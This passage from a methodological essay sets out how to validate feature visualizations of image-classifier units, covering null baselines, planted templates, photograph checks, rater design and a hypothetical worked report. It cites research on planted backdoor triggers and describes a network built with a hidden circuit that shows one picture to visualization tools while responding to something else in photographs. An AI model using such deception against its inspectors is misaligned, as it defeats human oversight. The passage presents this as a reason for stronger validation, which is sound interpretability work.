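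A picture of a cicada without the trigger would be accurate but incomplete, because the cicada output still responds to cicadas. Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers tend to produce unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults.

Planting a template allows a more exact test, in which the analyst adds a unit with known weights, visualizes it with the usual settings, and compares the picture with the weights. In a precedent for this test, Geirhos and colleagues added a filter in the form of the *Mona Lisa* to a network, and Olah's method then produced an image of the painting.

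Similarity to the template can be reported as a cosine, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, but a picture with a high cosine can still contain serious errors. In the five-pixel example, the picture for the unit that reads only the middle pixel has a cosine of 0.57. The picture for the unit that compares the middle pixel with its neighbours has a cosine of 0.88, even though the prior has nearly erased the comparison. The analyst should therefore report similarity separately for coarse and fine detail.

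When the units come from a sparse autoencoder, errors can arise before visualization begins. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. On a real language model, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Features from these partly random autoencoders would make another useful null baseline for visualizations.

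A method that fails on planted units can't recover that kind of pattern, but success is reassuring only for real units that resemble the planted ones, and nobody knows in advance which real units do.

### Checking against photographs

For the activation-similarity check, the analyst reports the score at each layer for both the visualization and the null pictures. A low score may reflect an unusual route through the network or just an odd background.

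Geirhos and colleagues showed why the check is necessary by building a unit that responded to feathers in photographs but whose visualization showed a donut. A small classifier in the circuit distinguished photographs from synthetic images and switched the unit's input accordingly. Altering every output unit in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The donut could outperform every null baseline because the unit does respond to donuts in synthetic images.

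Predicting responses to new photographs would also expose this unit. Meyer and colleagues regard held-out prediction as the practical test for models of neurons, because every such model is wrong to some degree and what matters is how well it predicts. To test a visualization, people or a program should predict activations for photographs that span the full activation range, not just the extremes. One group sees dataset examples, and another sees the same examples plus the visualization. Researchers should report how much the visualization improves the correlation between predicted and actual activations. If it brings no improvement, it adds nothing to the photographs for this purpose. Even an improvement may come from the visualization showing the feature's usual surroundings.

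The analyst tests the feature itself by editing it and measuring how the unit's activation changes. Editing the synthetic image is enough to test a claim about what drives the unit most, but to test a claim about photographs, the analyst removes the feature from some photographs, replaces it in others and adds it to photographs that lack it. The analyst also makes equally large edits elsewhere as controls, and subtracts the change in activation they cause from the change caused by editing the feature.

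The analyst should try several ways of filling the gap, because a grey patch may be neutral for one network and informative for another. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) searched for images that activated a late layer of nine classifiers as little as possible, and found that these images varied considerably with the architecture, training data and data augmentation.

Even a large change in activation doesn't show that the network uses the unit. To test this, the analyst sets the unit's activation to zero, or raises it, and measures the output. If the output changes, the unit can affect it. A lack of change is harder to interpret. *Dead Salmons* notes that redundant pathways can compensate for a disabled part.

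### Raters and sample size

Before anyone sees the pictures, the analyst writes down the proposed interpretation, the alternatives, and the result that would count against the proposed one. Raters who don't know the hypothesis then see real and null pictures in random order. The mix of pictures has to be the same for every method, because people's ratings of a picture depend on the other pictures they see. For example, Brinkman and colleagues point out that people rate male faces differently when female faces appear among them.

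Each unit contributes one score, however many people rate it. Treating the ratings rather than the units as the sample would repeat the error that inflated false positives in two-phase reverse correlation. Casper and colleagues report a standard error of at most 0.05, which is based on the 100 people who answered each question. It doesn't account for the choice of 12 triggers, and they acknowledge that another set might have given different results.

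Colin and colleagues measured how much adding neurons stabilizes the average score. They collected judgments on 80 neurons, then repeatedly drew smaller samples. The average score varied by 0.029 with 10 neurons, 0.014 with 30 and 0.006 with 60. When all 80 neurons were rated with only three trials each, on a single image, it varied by 0.028, so measuring 30 neurons thoroughly gave a more stable average than measuring 80 briefly.

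The standard error for 60 neurons is optimistic as a guide to the whole network. The results are consistent with sampling without replacement from 80 neurons, so a sample of 60 includes three quarters of them. Based on the same figures, sampling 60 neurons from a network with thousands would give a standard error of about 0.013.

### A hypothetical report

Suppose an analyst visualizes a randomly chosen channel of an image classifier, channel 212, and gets a picture that might show a bicycle wheel. The details and numbers in this example are invented.

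The search uses a Fourier parameterization, random shifts of up to 16 pixels, a penalty on squared pixel values and 1,000 steps from a grey image with faint noise. The analyst runs it five times and picks one picture at random, with no processing afterwards. A colleague who hasn't seen the pictures settles on two readings based on the channel's top photographs: "thin lines radiating from a point" and "a round rim". Twenty blind raters read eight descriptions and tick every one that fits. Fourteen tick the lines, so S is 0.70. Each null baseline has 39 units with one picture each.

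| Test | Hypothetical result for the lines |
|---|---|
| Prior alone (39 random sums of pixels) | Median 0.05 |
| Untrained weights | Median 0.10, MAD 0.05; scaled deviation 8.1, p = 0.025 |
| Random directions | Median 0.15, MAD 0.05; scaled deviation 7.4, p = 0.025 |
| Shuffled labels | Median 0.20, MAD 0.10; scaled deviation 3.4, p = 0.05 |
| Penalty ten times weaker or stronger | 0.65 and 0.55 |
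| Generator trained on varied photographs | 0.65 |
| Generator trained on landscapes without wheels | 0.60 |
| Planted units | Most raters tick the lines for 8 of 10 line templates and 1 of 10 disc templates |
| Similarity to processing of photographs, in the layer before the channel | 0.40, against a median of 0.05 for null pictures |
| Predictions for 200 held-out photographs | Correlation 0.52 with dataset examples, 0.54 with the picture added; 95 per cent interval for the gain −0.03 to 0.07 |
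| Edits to 50 bicycle photographs | Activation falls from 8.0 to 3.1 without spokes, and to 7.4 after control edits |
| Spokes added to 50 photographs of plain discs | Activation rises from 0.9 to 4.6, and to 1.1 after control edits |
| Channel set to zero | Accuracy on bicycles falls from 88 to 87 per cent, as it does for a typical other channel |

By contrast, raters tick the rim in 15% of cases with the Fourier parameterization, 90% with the generator trained on varied photographs and 10% with the landscape generator. Removing the rim from the bicycle photographs lowers the activation only to 7.3, about as much as a control edit does.

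The analyst can therefore claim that thin radiating lines activate channel 212, both in synthetic images and in photographs of bicycles. Claiming that the channel detects wheels would go too far, because the rim depends on the prior and barely affects the activation. The evidence for the claim about photographs comes from the edits. The picture helped the analyst choose what to edit, but it didn't improve predictions. There is no evidence that the network needs the channel to recognize bicycles, though other channels may have compensated for its loss.

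The shuffled-label result is the weakest of the three baselines. One of its 39 null channels scored at least 0.70, and all 39 came from a single retrained network, so they share any quirks of that training run. The report also covers only one channel. To claim that this method gives accurate pictures for the whole layer, the analyst would have to repeat the work on a random sample of channels.

### Objections

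Analysts have to choose a null baseline, and their choice can decide the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the untrained-weights test depends on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images designed to contain several objects. Heap and colleagues tried several kinds of randomization and found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the initial weights did.

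A technical detail can change whether a trained network appears to beat an untrained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) re-examines a finding that an untrained network predicted activity in an early visual area of the human brain better than a trained one, and traces the apparent advantage to a convention for normalizing the data. In feature visualization, an untrained network whose activations are on the wrong scale would give the prior too much or too little influence. The analyst should match the size of the weights, recompute any normalization statistics on real images, and report results for more than one kind of randomization. If the baselines disagree, the analyst should state which of them the picture beats.

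Every picture depends on priors, which is why Offert recommended avoiding single images. But a feature can still appear when the priors change. In the hypothetical report, the lines appeared under every prior, while the rim appeared under only some.

A harder problem is that two priors may agree because they share training data. Even generators trained on separate collections of photographs will both have learned that eyes come in pairs. Networks can also agree without any training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared randomly initialized versions of 79 architectures and found that they shared ways of distinguishing objects far more than chance would predict.

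The remedy is to measure agreement on null units as well. Suppose two generators both draw a face for 65 per cent of a layer's channels. If they also agree on a face for 60 per cent of random directions in an untrained network, their agreement is weak evidence about what the channels detect. At least one prior should not be trained on photographs, such as a hand-written penalty or the untrained generator of Ulyanov and colleagues. It will still share some assumptions with the others, particularly smoothness, so the planted units should include fine patterns.

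The last objection is that validation takes too long. At the 96 seconds per image that Zhou and colleagues report, a single machine would need about three years to make one picture for each of a million units, and people would then have to rate them. The baselines add little to this time because all units in a layer can share them. For a layer of 1,000 channels, the 117 null pictures in the hypothetical report would increase the number of pictures by 12 per cent. Testing random directions doesn't require retraining the network, but testing shuffled labels does, so the analyst can reserve shuffled labels for claims that depend on what the network learned from the real labels.

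Programs can replace some of the raters. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear and how similar a unit's example images are, and its measures often outperformed human participants on the same tasks. However, Casper and colleagues found that CLIP was worse than people at identifying planted triggers from synthetic pictures.

To assess a claim about a whole network, an analyst can test a random sample of its units. If 45 of 60 pass, the share for the network is about 75 per cent, give or take 11 percentage points. Any particular unit outside the sample would still need its own tests before anyone relied on its picture.

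Testing every unit also raises the risk of false positives, the problem that gave *Dead Salmons* its title. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "significant" responses because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for their number. Similarly, testing 1,000 meaningless units at the 5 per cent level would validate about 50 of them. The simplest correction requires a p below 0.00005 for each unit, which takes about 20,000 null pictures. An analyst with only 39 null pictures can still report how many units pass. If 300 of the 1,000 do, chance explains at most about 50 of them, but the analyst can't tell which units passed by chance.
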